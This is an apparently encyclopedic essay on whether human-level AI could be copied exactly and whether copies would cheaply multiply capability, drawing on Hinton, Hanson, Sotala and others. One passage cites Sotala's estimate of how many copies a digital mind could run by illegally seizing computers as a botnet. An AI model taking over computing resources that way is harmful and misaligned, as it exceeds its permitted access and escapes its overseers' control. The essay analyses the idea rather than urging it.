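# Whether a human-level machine intelligence can be copied exactly, and whether copies would cheaply multiply its capability

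## What a copy of a machine mind would have to contain

Copying a machine intelligence means making a second system that can do what the first one does. Today's AI systems are computer programs, which are easy to copy. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether a machine with human-level general ability would be too. Some hold that a mind depends on an enormous, fragile state that nobody could reproduce without error. Others answer that software copies perfectly, so one human-level system would soon become millions. Still others accept that copying would work but question whether a million copies would be cheap or do a million times the work. They disagree partly because "a copy" can mean a file, a running program, or a worker complete with memories, tools and unfinished jobs.

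Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, uses "digital mind" for any mind that runs on a computer. The term covers uploads, which are hypothetical human minds moved into software, and artificial general intelligence, which engineers might build with little or no resemblance to human psychology. Sotala also adopts a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. "Human-level" here means roughly as intelligent, in that sense, as a competent adult across most of the mental work people do. A system can meet this standard even if it is far better than people at algebra and worse at something else.

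Whether a copy would be the same person as the original is a separate question from whether it would be as capable. Sotala mentions that the law might treat an upload as the same person as before. A court could rule this way even if the upload had lost half its skills, or rule that a flawless copy was a new person, without changing what the copy could do.

### Weights and tokens

Large language models are currently the closest systems to a digital mind. A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. Developers store the weights in a file, and they normally stay fixed during inference, which means running the trained model.

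Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, set out how a model produces one token. The network processes all the text so far and computes a list of numbers, h, that represents it. Each token i in the vocabulary has its own learned list, wᵢ, and a learned offset, bᵢ. The token's score is

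zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, and higher values make the probabilities more even. In the tutorial's toy example, a customer has asked for a refund and h is (1.0, 0.5). The candidate "look up the order" has the learned list (2.0, 1.0) and no offset, so it scores 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. "Escalate the case" scores 1.35, "ask for clarification" 1.0 and "deny the request" −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 63.7, 20.2, 14.2 and 1.9 percent, respectively.

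The software then either takes the top candidate or draws one at random with those odds. It adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose internal state determines every later draw. Since each new token depends on all the earlier ones, a single different draw can change the rest of the text. The weights do not change during this process, but the text grows, and so does a cache of intermediate results that the software keeps to avoid recomputing them.

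### How big the file is

A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A link that carries 100 gigabits (100 billion bits) per second transfers them in 160 seconds if it runs at full speed. A 1-gigabit-per-second link takes about four and a half hours.

Open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, have published sizes, and several now exceed a trillion weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 5, 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*, from the Chinese news site IT之家. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max is nearly as large, and NVIDIA describes the hardware it needs as data-center scale. Shepparton News reports the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion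 weights (Shivam, 2026, *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*), and the French company Mistral's latest model, Large 4, has 1 trillion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

| Model | Weights | Size at 2 bytes each | Time at 100 Gb/s | Size at 4 bits each | Time at 100 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 448 s | 1.4 TB | 112 s |
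| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 4.8 TB | 384 s | 1.2 TB | 96 s |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 3.2 TB | 256 s | 0.8 TB | 64 s |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2.2 TB | 176 s | 0.55 TB | 44 s |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 2.0 TB | 160 s | 0.5 TB | 40 s |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 1.6 TB | 131 s | 0.4 TB | 33 s |

The last row is for Meta's model. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that the model's weights fit in the memory of two linked desktop computers, which have 1 terabyte in total. The weights would not fit at two bytes each, so the version that fits must use about 1.2 bytes per weight or less.

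Real files are a little larger than the calculations suggest. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, also has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot releases most of them at 4 bits. At 4 bits each, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, but a user's copy of the release on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, takes up 1.56 terabytes. It is larger because small blocks of weights share an extra scaling number and some parts of the network stay at 16 bits. Transferring the whole release at 100 gigabits per second would take about 125 seconds.

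Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights, under 4 percent, for any one token. It is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts (16 of 896 in Kimi K3). This saves computation, but a copy must still contain all the weights because the next token may go through different experts.

### What an agent adds

A language model alone turns text into more text. An agent is a program that puts the model in a loop, carries out the actions its output specifies, and feeds the results back in. Hydari and Iqbal write the state of an agent at round r as

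Sᵣ = (G, Cᵣ, Mᵣ, Toolsᵣ, Eᵣ)

For an agent that handles refunds, G is the goal of settling a dispute and Cᵣ is the conversation so far. Mᵣ is memory and retrieved material, such as the refund policy and the customer's history. Toolsᵣ is the set of available tools, for instance to look up an order or pay out money, and Eᵣ is the environment: the order database, the clock, the queue of waiting customers. In each round the model produces an output Yᵣ, and the program parses it into an action, Aᵣ = Parse(Yᵣ). The environment returns an observation Oᵣ, which depends on the action and on the environment's own condition at that moment. The program then updates the state:

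Sᵣ₊₁ = Update(Sᵣ, Yᵣ, Aᵣ, Oᵣ)

Sᵣ does not include the weights or the state of the random-number generator. Hydari and Iqbal represent the generator's state separately as Rᵣ. "Running state" means everything beyond the weights that affects what the system does next, so it includes both Sᵣ and Rᵣ.

Much of the running state is very small compared with the weights. Kimi K3 accepts at most 1,048,576 tokens of context, so at four bytes per token a full conversation takes about 4 megabytes, roughly one part in 370,000 of the weight file. The agent's working files and the memory of its running programs can add far more, but these are also data on a machine that the operator controls.

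Parts located elsewhere are harder to copy. The goal, the conversation and the memory are stored in files. So are the descriptions of the tools, though the service behind a tool may belong to another company. Only some of the environment can be copied. An operator can duplicate a working folder or take a snapshot of a database it owns, but it cannot duplicate a live website, the time of day or the customer. Two copies of the refund agent would deal with the same customer and the same bank account, so once one of them had paid, the other would be working in changed circumstances.

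### Three senses of "copy"

A bit-exact copy is one whose stored data match the original's in every bit. An exact replay is a copy that, given the same inputs, produces the same outputs step for step. A functional copy is as capable as the original and has the same dispositions, though its bits or outputs may differ.

Hydari and Iqbal show what an exact replay requires. If two replicas have the same weights, preceding text, decoding software and random-number state, and their arithmetic gives identical results, they compute the same probabilities and draw the same token. Their random-number states also advance in step, so the same holds for every later token. On ordinary servers, however, the arithmetic results often differ, which is one reason identical weights can give different outputs. An agent also needs identical observations, so a tester has to freeze the environment or play back recorded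 replies.

To multiply capability, a machine mind only has to be copied in the functional sense. An employer who wanted a thousand copies of a good engineer would want each one to be as capable as the original, and would gain nothing from having them all write the same sentences.

A weight file can be copied bit for bit, but a claim of exactness has to specify which bits match. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, by hudabey, repackages Kimi K3 for other software by moving the stored values without decoding them. The new files differ from Moonshot's, but every expert weight in them is bit-identical. Patronus AI's *Kimi-K3-NVFP4* rewrites the expert weights in a different number format. All 85,085,650,944 blocks, about 2.7 trillion weights, were converted without error. The converted model scored 92.96 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, and Moonshot lists 93.5 for the original. Because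 the weights are equal, the half-point gap more likely reflects how each company ran the test than any lost ability. A weight file alone is not enough to replay an earlier session exactly, because it contains none of the running state.

The second case is an agent that its operator pauses halfway through a job and restores on another machine. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes common agent frameworks as saving the conversation, memory, finished results and pending steps, but not the workspace or whatever is running in it. *DeltaBox* (2026) explains that this can go wrong because the workspace consists of files on disk and the memory of live processes, which depend on each other. If the operator restores only the files, a live process still holds contents that are no longer on the disk. If the operator restores only the process, it works on files that have since changed.

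*TenonAgent* (2026) avoids this by limiting what the agent may leave running. Each action must start as a fresh process and finish before the workspace shuts down, and anything that later actions need must be saved in designated folders. If the job needs a background server, the system abandons the attempt and keeps the original workspace running. In *Agent libOS* (2026), some differences between the copy and the original are deliberate. A duplicated agent receives a new identity, loses its pending model actions and cannot regain a permission that someone has revoked. These restrictions are sensible for security, but a copy without the original's permissions can do less.

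Small omissions can matter too. Kimi K3 writes out hidden reasoning before it answers, and in the documentation on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, Moonshot tells programmers to pass that reasoning back with every later message. In its example, the model lists five numbers in its reasoning and tells the user the first three, and the user then asks for the other two. A copy that received only the visible conversation would have no record of them, even if its weights were copied perfectly.

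Restoring a saved agent does not undo its actions in the outside world. If the refund agent paid a customer after the save, the payment stands. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that restored agents issued different tool calls than before, which defeated safeguards that detect duplicates by looking for identical requests. A paused agent's saved data can be copied bit for bit, but an exact replay also needs the random-number state and recorded replies from everything outside the agent. A functional copy is easier to make. It must preserve the workspace, hidden reasoning and permissions, but its wording can differ.

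A compressed model is the reverse case, where the bits differ by design because each weight is stored less precisely, for instance in 4 bits instead of 16. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.5 NVFP4* compares a 4-bit version of an older Kimi model with NVIDIA's own run of the original. The compressed model scored 87.3 against the original's 86.9 on MMLU Pro, a broad knowledge test, and 96.3 against 96.5 on a mathematics contest. It scored 0.7 points lower on one coding test and 1.0 higher on another. NVIDIA's run of the original differed from the developer's published scores by as much as a point, so these gaps are no larger than the difference between two runs of the same model.

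Some compression does more damage. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) tested a model of 125 billion weights. Compressing only the experts, which hold 96 percent of the weights, raised the error score by 0.2 percent in one 4-bit format. Compressing the remaining network layers as well raised it by 9.6 percent, and almost all of that damage came from 2 to 3 percent of the weights. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 GGUF* (2026) page offers a more heavily compressed version of Kimi K3, which cuts the file by about 40 percent to 2.67 bits per weight, though its maker did not own enough hardware to run it. This version omits the part that processes images, so it is not a functional copy, however well it handles text.

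All of these scores measure ability. A functional copy must also share the original's dispositions, such as when it refuses a request or how readily it admits a mistake, and these could change even if the model's mathematics scores stayed the same.

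## The case that a mind's state cannot be reproduced without error

Training produced the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. No programmer wrote them, and nobody can say what most of them do. People who doubt that anyone could copy a human-level machine start from facts like these. At its strongest, their argument runs as follows:

Premise 1: General intelligence rests on an enormous state whose parts are finely tuned to one another.

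Premise 2: Small errors in that state do damage out of proportion to their size.

Premise 3: Any process that copies so much state introduces errors.

Premise 4: Nobody understands the state well enough to find the errors and repair them.

Conclusion: Every copy is worse than its original, and a copy of a copy is worse again.

Each premise has some merit. In a neural network, each layer learns to work with the numbers that the layer before it produces, so the weights are useful only in combination. An error in an early layer passes through all the later ones, and one wrong token can change the rest of the text. In a large network, even a tiny error rate can produce many errors. If copying altered a hypothetical one weight in a billion, a copy of K3.1 Pro would have 2,800 wrong weights, and after a hundred rounds of copying, each made from the latest copy, there would be about 280,000. A wrong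 weight is also harder to repair than a damaged line of ordinary software, because it looks like any other number, while a programmer can often work out what the damaged line used to be.

Two of these steps look weak even without any measurements. Repair may not require understanding, because someone with a second, intact file can compare the two and restore the right number without knowing what it does. And damage builds up over generations only if people copy from copies. If an operator makes a thousand copies from one master file, each has only one generation's errors.

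The argument has several versions, in which exact copying fails because of the amount of data, the hardware, the difficulty of reading a mind's state, or changes that build up while the system runs.

### Sheer size

The simplest version relies on premise 3 and says that the more numbers there are to copy, the more of them will be copied wrongly. Nobody seems to have published a developed defence of this version for digital AI, but people raise it in discussion, often as part of a broader feeling that software is brittle. A commenter on *Head in the Cloud*, an essay arguing that an upload of your mind would not be you, paraphrases the essay's reasoning as "computer programs are fragile and can't self heal". The commenter thinks this is a hard engineering problem but sees no reason to call it impossible.

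Published sceptics about machine minds tend to assume that copying works. Belrose (2026), in *AIs are not people*, argues that AI can never be conscious, partly because people can copy, reset and repeat it endlessly. *Self-consciousness Cannot Be Programmed* similarly argues that a robot could be self-conscious only if nobody could copy it. If large models could not be copied, both arguments would lose a premise. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who is not one of these sceptics, also takes copying for granted in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, where he asks what it would mean to murder an AI when thousands of copies of its code and weights sit on various servers.

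Knight, in *The Incompatibility of Special Relativity and Conscious State Duplication*, argues that conscious states cannot be copied, because copying them would conflict with the identity over time that people associate with consciousness. Knight therefore rejects computational theories of mind. This conclusion does not rule out copying a program and its capabilities.

The size version could still be correct, even though no one has published a defence of it. Without one, the case rests on a factual claim about how often copying goes wrong, which engineers can measure.

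### Mortal computation

In a more developed version of the argument, the learned numbers might copy perfectly and still be useless. This version depends on a special reading of premise 1, that learning tunes the state to one particular device as well as to itself.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, introduced the term "mortal computation" in 2022. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) quotes his definition. Hinton describes a learning task that exploits unknown properties of the hardware, such as variations in its connections or in how its components respond to a signal. Because these properties differ between devices, the learned values are useful only on the device that learned them. Hinton calls the computation mortal because "it dies with the hardware".

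Analogue chips represent numbers by continuous quantities such as voltages, and two chips built to the same design have different physical irregularities. As the first chip learns, its weights come to compensate for its own irregularities. An engineer could copy those weights exactly onto the second chip, but it would behave differently because its irregularities are different. The second system might therefore not be a functional copy of the first, even though its weights are a bit-exact copy.

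The reason to build such hardware is to save energy. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* explains that digital computers need a lot of power and precise manufacture so that physically different machines can run exactly the same model. This was justified when people had to tell computers precisely what to do. If a computer learns what to do, engineers could stop separating software from hardware and use very low-power analogue circuits, as biology does. They would need a learning method that can exploit the circuits' properties without a good model of them. They would also need another way to pass on knowledge, since copying the weights would no longer work. A younger device could learn to mimic the outputs of an older one, but Hinton calls this process slow and painful.

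Citing mortal computation as a reason why today's models cannot be copied misreads Hinton, who does not think current AI is mortal in this sense. He holds that digital hardware can run many copies of exactly the same model, and counts this as a great advantage over brains. Thousands of copies can study different data and share what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights. In his abstract for the University of Bristol's Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture, Hinton calls digital minds immortal because they can survive the total destruction of their hardware as long as the connection strengths are stored somewhere. Digital computers can also learn by backpropagation, the standard training method for neural networks, which he says scales much better than any method yet found for analogue hardware.

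In OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), a physicist objects to Hinton's repeated use of the word "exactly". The physicist accepts that stored data can match in every bit, but points out that the arithmetic of running copies often differs slightly. This is an objection to exact replay, and it gives no reason to think the copies differ in ability. The physicist distinguishes between functioning the same way and performing exactly the same calculation.

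### Does general intelligence need mortal hardware?

If digital models can be copied perfectly, mortal computation matters here only if human-level intelligence requires it. Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, argue that it may. They accept that this would mean giving up the ability to duplicate programs or move them between machines, and they give two main reasons for accepting that loss.

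Their first reason is again energy. Landauer's principle sets a minimum for the heat that a computer must release when it erases one bit:

E = k_B T ln 2

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasing all 16 trillion bits of a trillion-weight file would need at least 46 billionths of a joule, which is almost nothing. Real computers use far more, and Ororbia and Friston blame much of the excess on moving data. Carrying numbers between a processor and separate memory chips takes nearly 100 times as much power as doing arithmetic on them. A brain avoids this because its connections both store what it has learned and process signals. Engineers can imitate the arrangement with a memristor crossbar, a grid of components that hold the weights and do the calculation in the same place.

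This is a good argument for bringing memory and processing together, but a weaker one for giving up copying, because a chip could do its arithmetic inside its memory and still be uniform enough to run weights copied from another chip. The energy saving also does not show that a machine that uses more energy cannot be intelligent.

The other reason is that, in Ororbia and Friston's view, intelligent behaviour grows out of an organism's need to keep itself in existence. Their definition of a mortal computer has five conditions. First, it must have a boundary through which it senses and acts on its surroundings, and an internal structure that models them. Second, it must need to stay in certain states to survive, and act to obtain the resources for this. Third, it must regulate itself, as a body regulates its temperature. Fourth, it must infer, learn and alter its own structure, in each case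 by reducing variational free energy, which is roughly the mismatch between what it predicts and what it senses. Fifth, its designers must develop the hardware and the computation together, so that the hardware physically carries out these processes.

They divide such machines into three classes and suggest that the most advanced, which can repair and reproduce themselves, would be ideal candidates for a form of general intelligence. Existing examples are much simpler. They include the homeostat, an electromechanical device that searched for settings to keep a variable within range, and xenobots, small self-healing clusters of frog cells. Organoids, tissues grown from stem cells, have learned to play the video game Pong.

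None of these comes close to human-level ability, and the systems that come closest are digital and have no body to keep alive. Ororbia and Friston acknowledge that language models are intelligent in some sense, though not in the way organisms are. They also write that one can simulate mortal computation by solving its equations of motion for a given model of the surroundings. If such a simulation ran on an ordinary computer and had the same abilities, its operator could copy it like any other program. The simulation would use more energy, and Ororbia and Friston would presumably deny that it was the real thing, but that might not matter to an employer who wanted a capable worker.

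### Kleiner's definition

Kleiner gives mortal computation a more formal definition, which starts from how ordinary software becomes portable. Every processor has an instruction set, a list of the elementary operations it can carry out. A program is a sequence of these operations, together with rules for how the result of one feeds into another. Any chip that implements the list can run the program, whatever its size or speed. Kleiner generalises this as follows:

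A computation is immortal if and only if it is a concatenation and combination of computations from some reference class. Otherwise, it is mortal.

"Concatenation" means carrying out operations in some order, and "combination" means using the results of some in others. It follows that any system S that can perform an immortal computation can also perform its reference computations. If C(S) is the set of computations that S can perform, then

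c ∈ C(S) ⇒ c_ref ⊂ C(S)

Kleiner applies this to consciousness by supposing that having a certain experience consists in performing some computation, c*, and that an animal that nobody could program has this experience. If c* were a program, the animal could perform its reference computations and would therefore count as programmable. So c* is not a program. Common programming languages can express every Turing computation, meaning anything that Alan Turing's idealised computer can carry out, so c* is not a Turing computation either, and must be mortal. Kleiner adds that an ordinary computer might still realise consciousness in some way that the theory does not yet settle.

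Kleiner finds two ways to read Hinton's account of mortal computation, and they differ on whether a copy is possible. On the epistemic reading, a mortal computation is an ordinary Turing computation that an outside programmer does not fully know, so someone who measured the device well enough could write the computation down and run it elsewhere. On the ontic reading, it uses physical properties that go beyond what a Turing machine can do, so no digital copy could be the same computation, however good the measurements.

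Kleiner leaves both readings open, but the proof seems to work only on the ontic one. It assumes that programmers can express every Turing computation as a program and that every program is immortal, so even a Turing computation that nobody knows would be immortal. The proof therefore requires nature to contain computations that no Turing machine performs. Hinton's definition requires much less, since unmeasured differences between two chips are enough to make the weights of one useless on the other. Hinton's kind of mortality is more plausible and may also be easier to overcome. In any case, Kleiner's theorem is about consciousness, and a machine might match human ability without being conscious.

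### Limits on reading a mind

Another version of premise 3, which applies mainly to brains, holds that errors arise in reading the original. Closer To Truth's *Virtual Immortality* raises the possibility that quantum events, which are unpredictable in principle, would prevent anyone from duplicating a brain perfectly. It also notes that quantum indeterminacy exists in bricks too, and that most neuroscientists think it operates at too low a level to affect how a brain works. Bess argues in *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body* that a person's identity unfolds over time, so a momentary scan would miss it, and a faithful record would have to follow the brain through years of development and contact with other people.

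A commenter's reply to *Uploads are Impossible* also bears on premise 2. A brain is constantly disturbed by its surroundings and the person survives, so whatever makes someone that person must depend on features that withstand small disturbances. We might hope to measure features that robust. The commenter compares this with emulating a computer chip, which does not require a map of every atom, but acknowledges that the reply assumes we know which features matter.

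Highfield (2026), in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, asks why anyone should expect a digital computer to reproduce a mind if it cannot faithfully simulate simple chaotic systems. In such systems small differences grow quickly, so rounding a number can change the outcome. This is a reason for caution about simulating a brain. A language model, however, already runs on rounded numbers, so copying it does not require approximating a continuous original. Its weights are also easy to read, since the computer must read them to run the model.

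### Decay in use

The last version relies on premise 4 and does not depend on copying errors. *Deconfusing AI and Evolution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is about a fully autonomous AI that keeps learning, replaces its own worn-out parts and needs no people to survive. According to the post, if a cosmic ray flips a bit, software can easily correct it by comparing the code with a reference copy. But code that is constantly learning has no fixed reference, so it becomes hard to say which changes are errors. Variants that help the system persist would spread, as in evolution. A controller meant to stop them could also go wrong, and would need a controller of its own.

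One commenter on the post objects that redundant copies could keep a central controller fixed while the systems under it adapt. Another says that software, including model weights, is already copied with perfect fidelity, and that random hardware faults will not make it evolve. A third accepts that the process might happen eventually but doubts that it would show up within the sun's lifetime. The author expects it to be much faster than biological evolution but doesn't calculate a rate, so it is hard to know what timescale the argument concerns. Even if the rate is fast, an operator could save the system's state today and make copies from that.

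### Minds that nobody can model

The fragile-state argument is different from the claim that nobody could build a human-level machine in the first place. Landgrebe and Smith make the latter claim on mathematical grounds in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which would take a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. They say such models are impossible for complex systems, including the brain, so artificial general intelligence is impossible. They think the same obstacle rules out machines with the general abilities of a crow, and they compare the project to building a perpetual motion machine. They kept the core argument in the second edition, published in 2025.

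Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they have shown only a practical impossibility, given the mathematics we have now. To prove more, they would have to rule out every kind of model anyone might yet invent. Rapaport also points out that a textbook they rely on describes complex systems as algorithmic.

His other objection is that perfect emulation may be unnecessary. People vary in intelligence, and a machine would only have to get somewhere within the human range, by whatever method worked. Similarly, a self-driving car does not have to be perfect, because human drivers are not. This seems right, and language models support it. Nobody derived them from a predictive model of the brain, yet they can converse fluently, which Landgrebe and Smith expected machines would never do.

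The dispute is about whether a human-level machine can be built. If Landgrebe and Smith are correct, there will never be one to copy. But if someone does build one, their argument is no reason to expect a second to be harder to make than the first. A computer copies a file by reading its bits and writing them somewhere else, without having to predict what the file will do when it runs.

### What each premise predicts

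Most of these claims can be tested, and there is already some evidence about premise 1. The compression tests on a model with 125 billion weights suggest that most weights do not need to be set precisely, though a small share may.

Premise 3 and the conclusion also need separate tests, because copying might introduce a few wrong bits without making the model any less capable. Premise 3 would then be true and the conclusion false. A fair test of the conclusion has to measure whether the result is still a functional copy.

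| Claim | What we should see if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The state is finely tuned | Slightly rounding the weights costs a lot of ability | A heavily rounded model does almost as well |
| Small errors do outsized damage | Changing a few random weights sharply lowers test scores | Scores hold up until many weights are wrong |
| Copying introduces errors | Copies differ from the original, and larger files differ in more places | Copies of very large files match in every bit |
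| Nobody can repair the errors | Damage remains even when an intact file is available | Operators restore the damaged file by comparison |
| Copies of copies get worse | Scores fall with each generation | The thousandth generation does as well as the first |
| Intelligence depends on particular hardware | Weights from one device fail on another of the same design | The same weights work equally well on both |
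| Physical limits prevent an adequate reading | Even the best possible scan misses something the mind needs | A coarser scan is enough to reproduce its abilities |
| Minds decay in use | A system that keeps learning gets worse in ways its operators cannot detect or undo | Operators detect the change and go back to a saved version |

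## The case that software minds copy perfectly and multiply cheaply

People who expect one machine mind to become millions start from an everyday fact about computers, which is that copying a program takes almost no effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, makes the case in a few lines. Artificial intelligences are software, so anyone with enough hardware can copy them quickly. "Hardware aside", each copy after the first costs almost nothing, and artificial minds could soon exist in great numbers. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

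1. A digital mind consists of data and a program.
2. Computers copy data without loss.
3. Creating the first such mind costs far more than running another.
4. More minds do more work.

If all four are true, one human-level system soon becomes a large workforce.

The first two premises describe a language model almost literally, since its weights are a file, but they are more speculative for a human mind. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagines that people might learn to upload brains before they learn to design an intelligent machine. Researchers would need a good model of small brain units, such as synapses or single cells, and a way to record the state of each unit and its connections. They could then run the model on a computer without knowing how the brain produces thought. Hanson compares this to porting software, since a programmer can move a program to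 a new language without understanding what the program is for.

Hanson accepts that a model that was not quite good enough would probably go mad. But he thinks a good enough model must exist, partly because brain states are stable against small disturbances, whereas the fragile-state argument assumes they are not. He also requires only a functional copy, which reproduces the brain's general behaviour without every detail. The upload's data could then be copied exactly, giving two identical minds that would diverge as their experiences differed.

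### A copy compared with a child

Sotala compares copying a digital mind with raising a person. A child takes nine months to gestate and usually two to three decades to become a productive worker. American parents spend between $216,000 and $252,000 over the first 18 years. A copied mind can start work at once, and copying it costs nothing beyond access to the hardware. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, add that an operator can delete a digital mind and immediately replace it with a fully formed one of the newest version.

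In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson suggested that the first human-level machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. These are guesses, but they show why the number of copies matters. If a machine cost $10 billion to develop and its owner ran a million copies, each copy would have to earn back only $10,000 of the development cost.

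Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* applies the same reasoning to descendants of today's language models. Once a firm has one AI with the skills of a top engineer, Patel writes, another copy "costs pennies", and the firm could afford to train that AI far more deeply than would ever pay off for a single employee. It could also copy a whole team that already works well together and give each copy a different project. Patel expects computing power to be the limit, and is only 25 percent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work.

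The comparison with a child covers the cost of raising a worker, nearly all of which a copy avoids, but it leaves out the cost of keeping the worker going. A copy needs hardware and electricity for as long as it runs, so Sotala's proviso about access to hardware matters a great deal, as one of his own estimates shows.

Sotala asks how many copies a digital mind could run if it took over ordinary computers illegally, as criminals do with botnets. He starts from Folding@home, a volunteer computing project whose 290,000 machines together managed about 10¹⁵ operations per second. He assumes that future computers will be a hundred times faster, that the mind could seize 350,000 of them, and that it needs 10¹³ operations per second:

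350,000 × 100 × (10¹⁵ / 290,000) / 10¹³ ≈ 12,000 copies

Sotala also cites an estimate that an upload would need between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations per second. Even at the low end of that range, the same botnet would provide only an eighth of the computing power needed to run one upload, although copying the file would be no harder.

Shulman and Bostrom reply that hardware need not stay scarce. Manufacturers can build more of it as long as the minds running on it earn enough to cover the cost, which has fallen enormously. A few expensive minds could therefore pay for many more, and their number could grow exponentially or faster until something else, such as natural resources, ran short.

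### Why a copy would end up earning only its keep

Copying also affects pay. Hanson illustrates this with an uploaded contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether copies of her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, spouse and belongings, while the copy would start from scratch. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could even borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan out of its earnings.

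Suppose that a contract lawyer earns w a year, that the hardware for one copy costs c, including loan repayments, and that this particular mind insists on a further m for itself. She will agree to another copy whenever

w > c + m

Each new copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers, which pushes w down. Copying stops when

w = c + m

Suppose, with invented figures, that the wage starts at $100,000, hardware costs $20,000, and the lawyer requires $30,000 for herself. She keeps agreeing to copies until the wage falls to $50,000. There are now more contract lawyers than before, many of them copies of her, but lawyers who won't work for that wage, whether human or uploaded, have to find something else to do.

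Even if most uploads refused to copy themselves on these terms, Hanson argues that a few willing ones would be enough, provided there were too many of them to collude to keep wages up. If another lawyer of equal skill asks for only $5,000 above the cost of her hardware, her copies bring the wage down to $25,000. Investors would look for people like her, because their copies would be the most likely to repay a loan. Over many rounds of copying, minds that ask for little would outnumber the rest, so m would shrink towards zero and the wage would approach c, the cost of running a copy.

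Hanson does not expect copies to become as poor as possible, because some spending, such as on leisure or new skills, makes a mind more productive in the long run. Lineages that cut this spending would lose out, and lineages that made copies just because they liked having them would too. An AI might reach the same result more directly, since m is zero from the start if the AI draws no pay and its owner decides how many copies to run.

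Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) adds that as people make more copies, they compete for computers and bid up the price of computing, so c rises while w falls. In the invented example, the two might meet at $40,000 instead of $20,000, and people would make fewer copies.

The argument also depends on competition, because an owner who controls all the copies of a mind might prefer to make fewer. Hanson compares training a mind to writing software, which companies sell for well above the cost of one more copy to recover what they spent on development. A family of copies might agree to limit its numbers for the same reason. Shulman points out that if an improved mind copied itself freely, wages would fall so fast that whoever paid for the improvement would get little of its value. Theft would then be very tempting. *Propositions Concerning Digital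 Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests that one act of digital piracy could cost a state much of its wealth if that wealth consisted mainly of the skills and knowledge in its digital minds.

Hanson expects delays too. Jobs differ, and people learn most of them by watching and working with colleagues, so a copied lawyer would still have to learn how a particular office works. Early uploads would also lack good bodies, so he thinks janitors would be safe from replacement for longer than programmers.

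The effect on human pay is less certain. In the 2008 article, Hanson explains that a machine competes with people at the tasks it takes over but raises the value of the tasks that go with them. Cheap mass-produced cars, for example, lowered the pay of saddle makers and raised the pay of car designers. Human wages can keep rising as long as people remain better at enough of the work. A human-level machine differs because it would become competitive at a huge number of tasks at about the same time. If machines eventually did everything better, most people could not live on their wages, but total wealth would still grow, and people who owned land or shares would become richer.

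Hanson gives three reasons why the economy would grow faster. Machine workers take far less time to make than human workers take to raise and educate. The price of computers falls faster than the economy grows, so the price of workers would fall just as fast. Computers would also improve faster as more people used and studied them. He suggests that the world economy, which doubles about every 15 years, might come to double in between a week and a month. He bases this on two earlier transitions, to farming and to industry, each of which sped up growth by a factor of between 60 and 250. Applied to 15 years, those factors give a doubling time of about three weeks to three months. Two past cases are thin evidence for either figure, but the argument that copying would speed up growth does not depend on them.

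### What copying offers besides numbers

If an accident destroys the hardware running a digital mind, the owner can load the latest backup onto another machine, and the mind loses only what has happened since that backup. Hanson mentions soldiers with recent backups. If these soldiers were destroyed, their commanders would lose equipment but none of the soldiers' experience and skill.

Copying a machine also copies its training. In Hanson's 2008 account, an employer would train a few machines intensively and then copy the best of them, at no more than the cost of a software update. Sotala thinks a single skill might also be copied, if skills are separable enough to move from one mind to another. That is a much bigger assumption, because copying only a mind's knowledge of contract law would require knowing where in the mind that knowledge is.

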